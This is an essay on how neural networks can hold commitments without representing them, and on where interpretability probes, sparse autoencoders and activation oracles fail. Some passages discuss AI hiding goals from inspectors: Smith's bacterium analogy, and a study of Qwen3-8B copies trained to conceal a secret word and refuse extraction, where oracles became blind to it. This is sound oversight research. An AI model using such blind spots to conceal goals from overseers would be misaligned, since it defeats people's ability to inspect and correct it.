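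A common objection is that attributing a disposition to a system redescribes its behaviour without explaining it. In Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid*, a candidate doctor explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", meaning a power to cause sleep. Saying that a model writes doctors as men because it is disposed to seems no better as an explanation.

Ryle regarded a statement about a disposition as a licence to infer what will happen in other cases. A well-specified disposition therefore lets an inspector predict what a model will do with prompts nobody has tried, which is often what the inspector needs most. It doesn't identify what in the model produces the behaviour, or show whether a single change would correct every case.

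Dispositionalists can accept that every disposition of a neural network has a causal basis in its weights while denying that this basis must represent anything. Sugar dissolves in water because of how its molecules interact with water molecules, and nothing in the sugar represents dissolving. On this reading, the claim that a commitment exists only in what a system does is about representation, and the behaviour can still have a causal explanation.

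### Smith's argument about neural networks

Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, applied this tradition to his field in *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). He challenged the strong feature hypothesis, with its complete catalogue of features, using Dennett's idea of tacit representation, and began with a version of the regress.

A chess player who works out moves on an internal picture of the board still has to decide how a knight may move on that picture, which is much the same problem as deciding it on the real board. A network could look up a stated rule about knights, but it can't look up a rule for every step. A collection of circuits and heuristics could produce legal knight moves without any feature that means "knights move like this". Smith made a similar point about features that researchers have found. Saying that a network recognises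 Arabic "with an Arabic feature" doesn't explain how it does so, because the feature might respond only to the letters of the alphabet or also to grammar.

His second example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess by playing against itself. It combines a neural network that evaluates positions with a search through possible continuations. Suppose it prefers move A to move B because a very deep search found better positions after A. According to Smith, there may be no part of the program, short of the whole system, that represents the reasons for this preference.

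AlphaZero is a weaker example than it looks. At the end of a search it has explicit numbers for A and B, and Smith acknowledges that something must represent the decision. His claim is about the reasons, which are spread across a great many evaluated positions. The search is also ordinary program code wrapped around a network, and Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model's weights. AlphaZero therefore shows that a system can have a preference without the reasons for it being readable in any one place, but it doesn't show how often this happens in language models.

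The third example is bacteria, which natural selection has shaped to behave, on the whole, as if they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible. A bacterium that swims towards food has internal chemistry that tracks whether the food concentration is rising, but none that tracks its number of descendants. It pursues fitness through many separate behaviours, each of which helped its ancestors reproduce. Smith worries that an AI model could pursue a goal in the same way. An inspector might find features for all the separate behaviours, see nothing alarming in any of them, and miss the goal they serve together.

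In a later review of the post, Smith thought he had been too cautious and that "is wrong" would have been a better title than "could be wrong". He now thinks the regress probably refutes any version of the hypothesis in which every feature has a single meaning that people can understand. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature, something has to explain how the feature understands it. He thinks a feature gets its meaning from what the network does with it, so researchers should use function to find out what is represented, rather than use representations to find out function. He also believes that the field has largely moved away from the strong hypothesis, and that sparse autoencoders remain useful for exploring and debugging models.

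Smith accepts that networks explicitly represent many things as directions in their activations. One example is the "refusal direction", which mediates whether a chat model declines a request. But he objects to the assumption that a similar direction must exist for every state an inspector cares about.

### Commitments fixed by the architecture

There is one kind of commitment that a network certainly has without representing it. *Wittgenstein and ML parameters vs architecture*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, describes two networks that judge from photographs whether two children are siblings. Being siblings is symmetric: if Jack is Jill's sibling, Jill is Jack's. Each photograph is a list of n numbers, v₁ for the first child and v₂ for the second. The first network computes

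y = σ(v₁ᵀ A v₂ + b)

where A is an n × n table of learned weights, b is a learned constant and σ squeezes the result into a value between 0 and 1. The second network learns only the upper triangle of a table, U, and fills in the rest by reflection:

y = σ(v₁ᵀ ½(U + Uᵀ) v₂ + b)

For example, if each photograph is just two numbers, with v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1), the first network's answer depends on the top right entry of A. If the photographs are swapped, it depends on the bottom left entry. Training has to make these two weights equal, and might not quite succeed. The second network uses a single weight for both, so the order of the photographs never matters, even before training. For photographs of 1,000 numbers each, the first network has 1,000,001 weights to learn and the second has 500,501.

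Once the first network is well trained, the two behave almost identically. The post calls the first network's belief that siblinghood is symmetric a "free belief", because training could have produced a different one. It calls the second network's a "hinge belief", because no setting of its weights could express a doubt. It draws the same contrast between a logic program that stores the premise "if x is y's sibling, y is x's sibling" and one with a rule of inference that allows the step directly. Achilles missed this distinction when he kept writing rules down as premises.

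Common architectures have similar commitments. Image networks often use *convolution*, which applies the same small set of weights at every position. In one dimension, with weights −1 and 1, each output is a number minus the one before it. The input 0, 0, 5, 5 gives 0, 5, 0, where the 5 marks a jump in brightness. Moving the jump one step along, to 0, 0, 0, 5, 5, gives 0, 0, 5, 0. The layer responds to an edge in the same way wherever it occurs, but none of its activations represents the rule that position does not matter. The whole network may not follow this rule, since image borders or a later layer can reintroduce position.

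Language models of the GPT type have a *causal mask*. At each word, the model computes a score for every word in the text and turns the scores into weights that determine how much information to take from each. The mask replaces the scores of later words with minus infinity, which makes their weights exactly zero. If the scores at the second word of a three-word text are 1, 1 and 3, the mask changes them to 1, 1 and −∞, and the weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The activations at "bank" are therefore the same in "the bank of the river" as in "the bank of England". The model can use "river" to interpret "bank" only once it reaches "river". This restriction holds for every prompt, although no state in the model represents it.

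The comparison between architectural commitments and Wittgenstein's hinges is loose. Many of his hinges come from upbringing, as Moyal-Sharrock emphasises, and the post's examples of human hinge beliefs include "today is not 1943", which is not part of the brain's structure. In a network, commitments like these would be in the learned weights, and further training could change them. Architectural commitments are the easiest to inspect, because anyone who has the code can work them out, though according to the post this is not always simple. They are usually too general to contain a presumption about doctors. But they show that a commitment can govern every output of a network even though no probe could find a state that represents it.

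### An agent that turned out to have plans

Research on one game-playing network shows why it can be premature to conclude that a commitment exists only in behaviour. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so one push against a wall can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network called DRC to play Sokoban using only rewards. They gave it no planner or explicit model of the game, but it behaved like a planner and solved more puzzles when it had extra time before its first move. It was still unclear whether DRC formed plans or had learned many habits that looked like planning.

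Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a DRC agent playing on an 8 × 8 grid with four boxes. DRC is a convolutional network, so each square has its own activations, 32 in each of three layers. The researchers guessed that a plan would specify, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either value could also be "never". They trained probes to predict these values from a layer's 32 activations at a square, and the probes did far better than probes that saw only the board.

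The predictions, when drawn on the board, formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes changed if the first attempt ran into an obstacle. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before acting, the predictions became more accurate during the wait.

To test whether the agent used these states, Bush and colleagues built puzzles with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and a direction leading to the long route where that route begins. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route. The table gives the success rates over 200 puzzles of each type, with vectors from untrained, random probes for comparison.

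| Layer | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The comparison is weak for boxes in the first layer, because the random vectors sometimes worked surprisingly often and their results varied widely from one probe to the next, but it leaves little doubt in the third layer. The test also used puzzles that the researchers had designed for the purpose. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder test with a similar agent on standard difficult puzzles. Their probe predicted the movements of boxes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Changing the probe's reading redirected a box as intended in 49.3% of cases,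 and in 82.5% when they counted success in any alternative direction that did not obviously ruin the puzzle.

The agent has explicit plans by the standard Cummins suggested, because other processes in the network use them. An observer in 2019 who said its planning existed only in its behaviour would have been wrong. But the researchers had advantages that someone inspecting a language model lacks. The network has only about 1.3 million weights, a plan in Sokoban maps neatly onto the board, and they knew which facts to probe for.

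A follow-up study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), found both kinds of commitment in the same agent and found that probes were unnecessary. Of the 96 activations at each square, 59 belonged to *path channels*, most of which indicate that a box or the agent will move in a certain direction from there. When the researchers stopped these channels from carrying information from one step to the next, the share of puzzles solved dropped by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%.

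The rules for making plans are in the convolutional weights, not the activations. These weights extend a path from one square to the next. One set continues a path in a straight line and another turns a corner. The straight-line weights are larger, so the agent prefers to turn only when it cannot go straight. Taufeeque and colleagues report no channel that represents this preference, which lies in the relative size of the two sets of weights. None of the channels they could label represents the aim of getting boxes onto targets, although 21 channels remain unexplained. Some channels mark where the targets are, and the weights start building paths from there. This is close to Smith's bacterium, except that the agent also has explicit plans.

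The 2025 results also count against the idea that such a rule exists *only* in what the agent does. The researchers located the weights that extend paths and multiplied them by 1.4. The agent, which had trained only on small boards, could then hold much longer paths together, and it solved a puzzle on a 40 × 40 board. The agent follows this rule without representing it, yet the researchers could change the rule by finding and adjusting the weights that carry it out.

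## The view that unstated rules are found in causal structure

No activation in the Sokoban agent represents its rule for extending paths, yet researchers could find the rule and change it. In the 1980s, several philosophers of language developed an account in which having such a tacit rule depends on a shared mechanism. They were thinking of human speakers, who follow many grammatical rules they cannot state, and they faced a problem that W. V. Quine had raised.

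### Rules that fit and rules that guide

In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970), Quine distinguished between behaviour that *fits* a rule, which the rule correctly describes, and behaviour that a rule *guides*, which the rule helps to cause. For Quine, a rule could guide only someone who knew it and could state it. He imagined boys at two Danish schools who learn English from two different systems of grammar. Both systems allow the same sentences, so the boys end up sounding alike. The English of all the boys fits both systems, as does that of native speakers, who learned neither, but each system guides only the boys who learned it.

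The linguist Noam Chomsky held that rules guide native speakers through tacit knowledge. Quine asked what could make it true that one system of rules guides them when an equivalent system fits their judgments equally well. Asking speakers which sentences sound right cannot settle this, because both systems allow the same sentences. According to King, in *Quine and Chomsky*, the general consensus is that Chomsky answered Quine adequately, though King disagrees. An inspector who sees only an AI model's outputs likewise cannot tell which of two rules guides the model if both predict the same outputs.

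Saul Kripke drew a more radical problem from Wittgenstein in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. Her answers so far fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition", which gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Asked for 68 + 57, she should say 125 if she is adding and 5 if she is quadding. More past answers would not settle which rule she is following, since one can always define another rule that departs from addition just beyond the cases she has answered. Similarly, if a tester tries network B only on evidence with likelihood ratios up to 200, its answers fit both a 1% base rate for all patients and a rule that switches to 10% above 200.

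Anyone who inspects B can see that it adds −4.6 whatever the evidence. Kripke anticipated this kind of reply. He objected that a real adding machine can handle only so many digits and sometimes breaks down, and that only its designer's intentions make one output correct and another a malfunction. Even if the same is true of a trained network, B's weights determine what it will answer for any evidence the hardware can process, including evidence nobody has tried. An inspector can therefore predict B's behaviour, even though the weights don't settle which answers are mistakes.

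### Evans's hundred sentences

In "Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge" (1981), Gareth Evans proposed a way to choose between rule systems that fit the same behaviour. He imagined a language with ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on). The name a refers to John and F means "bald", so Fa means that John is bald. Each predicate can combine with each name, giving 100 sentences.

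One theory of this language is a list of 100 rules, each giving the meaning of one sentence. Another has a rule for each of the 20 words, plus a rule for combining them, under which a sentence is true if its predicate applies to the thing named. The two theories assign the same meaning to every sentence, so testing a speaker's understanding of all 100 would not show which is right.

Evans treated the theories as claims about causes. His condition for the word theory, which Wright (1986) quotes in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, is that the speaker must have twenty internal states, one for each word. Two of these states help to explain the reaction to any given sentence, and each state helps to explain the reactions to ten sentences. The list theory instead requires 100 separate states.

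These claims lead to different predictions about learning. Together, the ten sentences Fa, Gb, Hc and so on contain every word once. A learner who acquires a state for each word, and can tell what each word contributes, could go on to understand the other 90 sentences, while a learner who acquires a list would understand only the ten.

They also differ in how forgetting works. A speaker who loses the state for a should lose all ten sentences containing a at once. If a speaker with a list lost ten sentences at random, the odds against all ten sharing a word would be roughly 870 billion to one, because only twenty of the about 17.3 trillion ways to pick ten sentences out of 100 fit that pattern.

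Evans thought that a satisfactory account of the speaker's brain would be decisive. Wright objected that evidence about learning and loss would determine which account of the brain to accept in the first place. Wright's objection also applies to neural networks, where researchers can read every weight but the weights are not already grouped into mechanisms.

### The speaker with the faulty plumbing

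The calculation assumes that a speaker with a list would lose sentences independently of each other. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), a philosophical blog post, retells Martin Davies's example of a speaker who would not. This speaker has a list of 100 meanings in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells, and the cells need two kinds of nutrient. If one kind flows along the rows and the other along the columns, a single blockage wipes out every sentence containing a particular word, as the word theory predicts, although the speaker has only a list. Davies said the problem is that the supply of nutrients is not sensitive to the information in the cells.

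He therefore added evidence about revision. If the name *a* comes to refer to somebody else, a speaker with a rule for *a* can reinterpret all ten sentences by changing that rule, while the speaker with the grid has to correct ten cells.

Revision also distinguishes the word theory from a close rival with only twenty rules. The rival has no separate rule of combination, because each predicate's rule already specifies what the predicate means when combined with a name. Suppose the community starts using these sentences to describe how people used to be, so that Fa means that John was once bald. Someone with a single rule of combination can reinterpret all 100 sentences by changing that rule, whereas someone with the rival set has to change the rules for all ten predicates, each of which covers only ten sentences.

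The table gives the number of sentences affected in each case, assuming that the speaker knows which word or rule a correction concerns.

| Event | List | List with shared nutrients | Twenty rules | Twenty-one rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner studies ten sentences that contain every word | 10 understood | 10 understood | 100 understood | 100 understood |
| One state or supply line fails | 1 lost | 10 lost | 10 lost | 10 lost, or 100 if combination fails |
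| Speaker makes one correction after a changes its reference | 1 corrected | 1 corrected | 10 corrected | 10 corrected |
| Speaker makes one correction after the way of combining changes | 1 corrected | 1 corrected | 10 corrected | 100 corrected |

Watching the speaker with the grid learn the language would also have exposed them, but somebody who meets an adult speaker or a finished model has usually missed that stage. Evidence from revision is not conclusive either. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* asks whether a nutrient story could be told about revision too. Such a story is easy to imagine for a neural network, because a single step of fine-tuning adjusts many weights at once. Ten separately stored answers could change together because training acted on all of them, even if the model produces each one by a different mechanism. A shared mechanism would be much more likely if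 the answers also failed together when researchers disabled one part of the finished model.

### The missing twenty-first state

Wright noticed that the word theory has 21 rules but Evans requires only 20 states. Evans defines the states for a and F so that anyone who has both is already disposed to understand Fa. The rule of combination therefore needs no state of its own, yet the theory would be useless without that rule. Wright concluded that Evans had not given a satisfactory interpretation of the theory.

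This gap matters for detection because the rule of combination applies to every sentence, which makes it the closest thing in the little language to a background commitment. Even if the rule did have its own mechanism, its failure would affect all 100 sentences, and an observer could easily mistake that for deafness. Evidence from loss works best for a rule that covers only some cases, because the others provide a comparison. For the widest commitments, an observer learns more by altering the rule than by destroying it. For instance, changing −4.6 to −2.2 in network B corrected every answer at once, which random damage would almost never do.

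Wright also objected that the evidence shows which reactions share a cause but nothing about meaning. One could keep the list of 100 sentence meanings and add that a single neural state contributes to understanding every sentence containing "a". *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* reports Alexander Miller's reply that a theory is a theory of meaning if its success depends on giving the right meanings, whatever its rules mention.

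Wright's objection is more damaging when nobody knows the rules in advance. Suppose researchers find one component that makes a model write doctors as men. The underlying rule might cover only doctors, or anyone in a well-paid profession. The shared cause is real either way, but researchers would have to test other cases, such as judges and pilots, to learn how far the rule extends.

### Davies's conditions and the trouble with networks

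In 1990 Davies applied the account to neural networks. Budding explains his three conditions with an imaginary network that completes prompts about tourist attractions with either "Paris" or "Berlin".

*Semantic description* requires the network's inputs and outputs to stand for something, as prompts about the Eiffel Tower and the answer "Paris" plainly do, but it doesn't require this of the mechanism between them.

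*Causal systematicity* requires a network's processing to follow the pattern in the meanings of its inputs and outputs. One component, a causal common factor, should mediate all the answers about the Eiffel Tower, and another should mediate all those about the Brandenburg Gate. A network that had memorised every prompt separately would fail this condition. The condition is always relative to some pattern, so a component might be a common factor for answers about the Eiffel Tower but not for answers about French landmarks.

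Davies required a network's inputs to have *syntactic structure*, which here means that inputs with the same meaning share a physical property that sends them to the same machinery. For example, one unit might be active for every prompt about the Eiffel Tower. A vending machine works in a similar way. It can't detect what a coin is worth, and can treat all coins of one value alike only because they share a size and weight, so they affect its parts in the same way.

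Davies thought that networks with distributed representations fail this last condition. Each item is represented by a pattern across many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. An item's pattern also shifts with context, as Paul Smolensky had pointed out in 1988. In Budding's example, "coffee" has slightly different patterns in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". If the inputs about coffee don't all share some property, nothing guarantees that they engage the same machinery. On Davies's view, it can be only approximately true that such a network has tacit rules.

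Jürgen Schröder, a different philosopher from the Schroeder who rejects hinge propositions, objected in 1998 that this criterion puts distributed networks in the same class as look-up tables. A table has no tacit rule because it has a separate entry for every case. A distributed network has none, by Davies's standard, because its cases share so much machinery that no part of it belongs to a single rule. It seems odd to treat these as the same. Consider a network with two inputs and two weights:

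output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

If the weights w₁ and w₂ are 4 and 2, the network outputs 6 for the input (1, 1) and 2 for the input (1, −1). Both weights contribute to both outputs. Raising w₁ to 5 changes the outputs to 7 and 3, whereas changing one entry in a table does not affect the others. With the original weights, the network also outputs 4 for the new input (1, 0), which has no entry in the table.

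Schröder proposed revising the criterion to allow one physical basis to support several dispositions. Copper conducts both heat and electricity mainly because of the same free electrons, and nobody concludes that it lacks either disposition. He also thought that an unstated rule might be psychologically real without causing anything on its own. Wright had already suggested something similar about homing pigeons. In his view, we explain how they find their way by writing a program that would do it and then showing that the pigeon's brain embodies that program. He saw no reason to expect a separate piece of brain for each line of the program.

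The looser criterion suits real networks better, but it brings back Quine's problem. If a rule need not have its own part of the network, it is harder to say how a network that has the rule differs from one whose behaviour merely fits it. Wright admitted that the idea of a system embodying information still needed clarifying. The stricter criterion is still better for inspecting a network, because an experiment can refute the claim that the network meets it. But a negative result rules out only a separable mechanism, and the network may still have the tendency.

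### Budding's weaker condition

Budding accepts Davies's first two conditions but relaxes the requirement of an identical shared property. A language model first converts each word into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, and words with similar meanings have similar embeddings. She argues that inputs with similar meanings therefore lie close together, and that the model tends to process them in the same way as a result. As evidence for a shared mechanism, she cites an experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022), in which editing one stored fact also changed the model's answers to paraphrased prompts about it. She calls this evidence preliminary and acknowledges that it is hard to confirm that the pathways are identical.

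The first step of her argument is more secure than it needs to be when two prompts share a word. In a typical language model, the embedding layer looks up the same numbers for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" as in "a cup of coffee", apart from information about position in some models. Context changes them only in later layers. The step is harder to establish for prompts that share a meaning but no distinctive word, such as "the Eiffel Tower" and "the tallest landmark on the Champ de Mars". Later layers have to bring these together, and whether they do depends on the particular trained model.

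Two inputs may not share a mechanism even when they are close. For example, a network can compute the distance between x and 1 by adding the outputs of two units. The first unit outputs x − 1 if that is positive and 0 otherwise, and the second does the same with 1 − x. The network gives 0.02 for both 0.98 and 1.02, but the answer for 1.02 comes entirely from the first unit and the answer for 0.98 comes entirely from the second. Removing the first unit changes the answer for 1.02 to 0 and leaves the answer for 0.98 the same. Close inputs are still likely to share processing, because a smooth calculation treats similar inputs similarly.

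It is also a poor guide to wide commitments. Paraphrases of one question about the Eiffel Tower are close in meaning, but a presumption that doctors are men would apply to a surgeon in a thriller, a reference letter for a paediatrician and a joke about a ship's doctor, which may have little else in common. Network B's presumption about the base rate doesn't depend on closeness, since B adds −4.6 to every input. So Budding's argument makes it plausible that language models have one mechanism for a narrow fact, but gives much less reason to expect one for a background commitment. That would require the inputs to share some property that the model detects or, as in B, to pass through the same machinery whatever they contain.

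In its stricter sense, "tacit" covers only structures that nobody could describe even in principle. Budding adds that whether a structure counts depends partly on the observer's vocabulary, because a structure that cannot be described in everyday terms might be describable in technical ones. Davies's conditions do not require the machinery itself to have a meaning, so researchers could show that one component governs a group of loan decisions, and change it, even if they had no concept that covers exactly those applicants. But they could not have found the component by training a probe, because without such a concept they could not have labelled the training examples.

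### Whether a shared mechanism is an explicit representation after all

The component that links the Eiffel Tower to Paris looks a lot like a database entry once researchers have found it and can overwrite it. Someone who thinks all governing commitments are represented could claim it as another example. On Cummins's criterion, whether the component counts as a representation depends on how the rest of the system can use it. Evans had a similar test for belief.

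Wright uses poison to illustrate how a belief differs from a mere aversion. A man who believes that a substance is poisonous may avoid it, keep it away from his family, or take a little every day to build up resistance, depending on what else he believes and wants. A rat that fell ill after eating the substance simply avoids it. Evans thought that tacit knowledge of a language resembles the rat's aversion, because it serves only speaking and understanding and does not combine with other beliefs to produce new ones. He therefore denied that it was belief. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* denies that it is knowledge of any kind, since the speaker need not grasp the concepts in the theory. A tacit rule in a neural network can matter to an inspector whether or not it counts as knowledge.

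By Evans's test, B's −4.6 is not an explicit representation, because it enters one addition and B cannot use it for anything else. By contrast, Budding reports that after the model was edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, it described walking past the Brandenburg Gate to reach the tower. The model had combined the new location with something else it had learned about Berlin. Her best evidence for tacit knowledge may therefore be evidence of something closer to explicit representation, a fact that the weights supply and that later processing uses in several ways.

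The same test applies to the presumption about doctors. If the model reads in a story that everyone on a committee is a doctor and infers that the committee has no women, the presumption has combined with new information, as a belief would. If the presumption only affects the choice between "he" and "she" after the word "doctor", it is more like the rat's aversion, and asking the model what it thinks about doctors may not reveal it.

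## What probes and similar methods can miss

A model may have a presumption about doctors that a probe fails to find, and a presumption that the probe does find may not affect what the model writes. The probe is bound to fail if the presumption governs the model's behaviour without being explicitly represented.

### A commitment that never varies

A probe learns what distinguishes examples that have a property from examples that lack it. If every example has the property, the easiest way to fit the data is to set all the weights in W to zero and the bias b to a large positive number. The probe then outputs "yes" whatever the activations are, so it is right on every example without having learned anything about the model.

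Information theory turns this into a general limit. The *entropy* of a label Y measures how uncertain someone is about the label before looking at the activations:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A label that is true of half the inputs has an entropy of 1 bit. A label that is true of 99% of them has about 0.08 bits, and one that is always true has 0. The *mutual information* between the activations h and the label is the amount by which reading h reduces the uncertainty:

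I(h; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | h)

In the identity I(h; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | h), the last term is the uncertainty about Y that remains after reading h. It cannot be negative, so I(h; Y) ≤ H(Y). If a commitment holds on every input, Y never varies, so H(Y) is zero and there is nothing to decode. This limit applies to any probe, linear or not, because H(Y) depends only on the data.

Network B, the classifier that adds a fixed −4.6 to the evidence on every patient, has a disposition that a probe can miss. The label "B presumes that 1% of patients are ill" is true for every patient, so a probe has no contrasting examples to learn from. The presumption has a large effect on the activations, but it lowers every patient's log-odds by the same amount, so the activations include no example without it.

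The inspector might try to create contrast by varying the note on how common the disease is. B doesn't use the note but still receives it, so its earliest activations contain the figure. A probe trained on notes that give 1% and 10% could read the figure perfectly. For a patient at the second clinic, the probe would output 10%, while B would still act as if the figure were 1%. Probing a language model with sentences for and against "doctors are men" carries the same risk, because the model's own presumption may stay the same whichever sentence it is given.

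The limit also applies to explicit representations if the inspector never varies what they represent. Network A represents the base rate in an activation, but if all the notes give 1%, that activation is −4.6 for every patient, and a probe for it has no variation to learn from. A failed probe is therefore evidence that a property is absent only if the inspector knows that the property would have varied across the test inputs.

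Sparse autoencoders need no labels but have a similar difficulty. They usually add a constant vector to every reconstruction. Training does not penalise the size of this vector, so anything present in every activation incurs the least penalty if it is stored there. Researchers name features by looking at the inputs that activate them most strongly, but they cannot do this for the constant vector because it is the same for every input.

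### Comparing one model with another

A commitment that is constant within one model may differ between models. Suppose the inspector gives the same patients to B and to a twin trained at a clinic where 10% of patients are ill. The label "this activation comes from a network that presumes 1%" now varies, with an entropy of 1 bit if half of the activations come from each network. The twin's log-odds are 2.4 higher for every patient, so a probe that also has access to the strength of the evidence can tell the networks apart. Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, can provide the same contrast if the commitment developed partway through.

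This is a good reply to the argument, but it needs a comparison model that lacks the commitment. Every language model trained on ordinary text may have picked up the same presumption about doctors, and a checkpoint early enough to lack it will also lack most of the model's other knowledge. If a commitment is part of the architecture, as the causal mask is, every checkpoint has it. Any two models being compared will also differ in other ways, and the probe could be detecting one of those differences instead.

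The last problem arose in a study by Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*. They fine-tuned 20 copies of Qwen3-8B, an open language model, to play a guessing game. Each copy had one of five secret words and learned to avoid saying it. Some copies learned to give helpful clues, and others learned to refuse attempts to extract the word. A linear probe identified the secret word from a copy's activations almost perfectly, even when the copy was responding to an unrelated request. But the training and test data included activations from the same copies, so the probe may have learned to recognise individual copies. Bersia and Gaintseva therefore treat the result on unrelated requests as a sign that the fine-tuning left a persistent trace, and don't claim that the copy was using the word.

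They also compared each copy directly with the original model. They subtracted the original's average activations from the copy's on the same kind of prompt, then applied the model's final scoring step to the difference. This worked best when the copy was already using the secret word, which is when an inspector needs the method least. The word ranked high when the helpful copies were giving clues. It ranked much lower on unrelated requests, and for some of the copies trained to refuse, it did little better than a shuffled baseline.

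The main experiment concerned *activation oracles*, language models trained to answer questions in words about another model's activations. Researchers insert these activations among the oracle's own. Surprisingly, training an oracle on a copy that hides "leaf" made it worse at finding "leaf". The table gives the results for copies that were trained only on the game and gave helpful clues.

| The oracle trained on activations from | Secret word named exactly |
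|---|---|
| The original model | 94% |
| A copy with a different secret word | 71% |
| A copy with the same secret word | 35% |

Training the oracle on any fine-tuned copy lowered its accuracy somewhat, and training it on a copy with the same secret word lowered it by a further 36 points. The differences were smaller for copies trained to refuse, on which all the oracles did poorly. When a copy had both "leaf" and "moon" as secret words, the leaf oracle tended to miss "leaf" and detect "moon", while the moon oracle did the reverse.

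Linear probes could still find the missing word in the failing oracles' late activations, and removing the effects of the oracle's training from layers 18 to 23 did the most to bring the word back into the answers. The oracle may have learned to disregard the word because it was in the background of every training activation but never helped with an answer, since the questions and correct answers were the same for all the oracles. Unlike B's presumption, the word was readable all along, since the oracle trained on the original model could read it. A tester can catch this kind of blind spot by trying an oracle on models with planted secrets, but the evidence for the blind spot so far comes from one model and five words.

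### Information that a model carries without using it

Even when a property does vary across inputs, a probe's result can mislead in four ways:

- The model carries the property in its activations but doesn't use it.
- The probe has learned to work out the property itself.
- The model uses the property but encodes it in a form that a linear probe cannot read.
- The experimenter is probing for a concept that differs slightly from the one the model uses.

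The first two produce false alarms about what governs a model, and the others make a probe miss something that does.

Probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers found many kinds of information in networks' activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount this history in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and urge caution about what the presence of information shows. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) adopt a criterion close to Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use, but also require that the model exploit a feature in a way that explains its success.

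A model's answers can be much less accurate than a probe that reads the same information from inside the model. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (Liang, Cheng and Wajid, 2026) tested eight open language models on technical drawings. Each drawing was a text listing shapes and their measurements, with every statement about how the shapes relate removed. The task was to choose which of eight labels, such as "parallel", "tangent" or "no constraint", applied to a pair of shapes. Linear probes scored about 0.7, where chance is 0.125 and a perfect score is 1. When asked about the same pairs, the models scored between 0.03 and 0.34. Mistral-7B answered "coincident" 99.8% of the time.

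The comparison was uneven because the probes had learned from thousands of labelled pairs and the models had seen none. Some models also favoured certain words regardless of the drawing, and correcting for this raised the models' scores to between 0.14 and 0.38. Fine-tuning three of the models on 400 labelled pairs raised their scores to between 0.64 and 0.70. Liang and his co-authors acknowledge that they cannot tell whether fine-tuning connected existing information to the answers or changed the information.

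The study's interventions do not settle whether the model uses this information. Steering the activations from "no constraint" towards "parallel" produced the answer "parallel" in at most 7% of cases, which was not consistently better than steering in random directions. In another test, the researchers damaged the activations for one shape and then restored them layer by layer. This repaired many of the probe's predictions, which shows what the probe depends on but not what the model depends on. The study establishes that information a probe can read may not affect a model's answers to one kind of question. The model could still use that information elsewhere, for example when completing a drawing.

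### When the probe does the work

In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check on whether a probe has memorised its examples. They gave each word an arbitrary label and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels, which they called a *control task*. A probe's *selectivity* is its score on the real task minus its score on the control task, and it is low when the probe can learn arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones.

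Probes still need to be checked with a control task. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, trained flexible probes to read the colours of objects from several models. In six cases, the correct colour was among the probe's ten best guesses more than 82% of the time, but a control task showed that the probes were relying on how often each colour occurred, so Nadaf rejected all six results.

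A probe can pass this check and still reveal little about the model. *FactoryBench* (2026), a set of test questions about industrial robots, includes a probing study of the language model Qwen3-4B. The researchers gave the model sensor readings from robot arms and trained a probe to detect whether the robot had a fault. The probe was right 83% of the time, and its selectivity was high enough to rule out memorising. When asked the same question, the model always answered that there was a fault, which was right only 37% of the time.

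The same type of probe scored 84% on an untrained network with random weights, and 83% on simple statistics of the readings without any network. The probe result therefore doesn't show that the model could recognise faults but was unable to report them. The information was already in the input, and even a random network preserved enough of it for a probe to use. The researchers correctly describe the model's poor answers as a failure to read out what its activations contain, but in this case the activations contain little more than a copy of the question.

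The table compares the two studies. The first two rows give scores on the scale from 0 to 1 used for the drawings, and the others give the proportion of correct answers. "Overall status" is whether a drawing has too few constraints, too many or the right number.

| Property | Probe on trained model | Probe on untrained network | Best result from the input alone | Model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
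| Relation between two shapes | 0.68–0.72 | 0.48–0.55 | 0.70 | 0.03–0.34 |
| Overall status of a drawing | 0.72–0.74 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.70 | not tested |
| Whether a robot has a fault | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| Which of six faults it has | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.13 |

Training made only the relation between two shapes much easier to read from the activations. For the type of fault, the trained model did no better than the untrained one, as a difference of 0.03 on a test of 61 items is not meaningful. The researchers also caution that this result doesn't prove the information is absent, since a probe near chance gives only a lower bound on what the activations contain.

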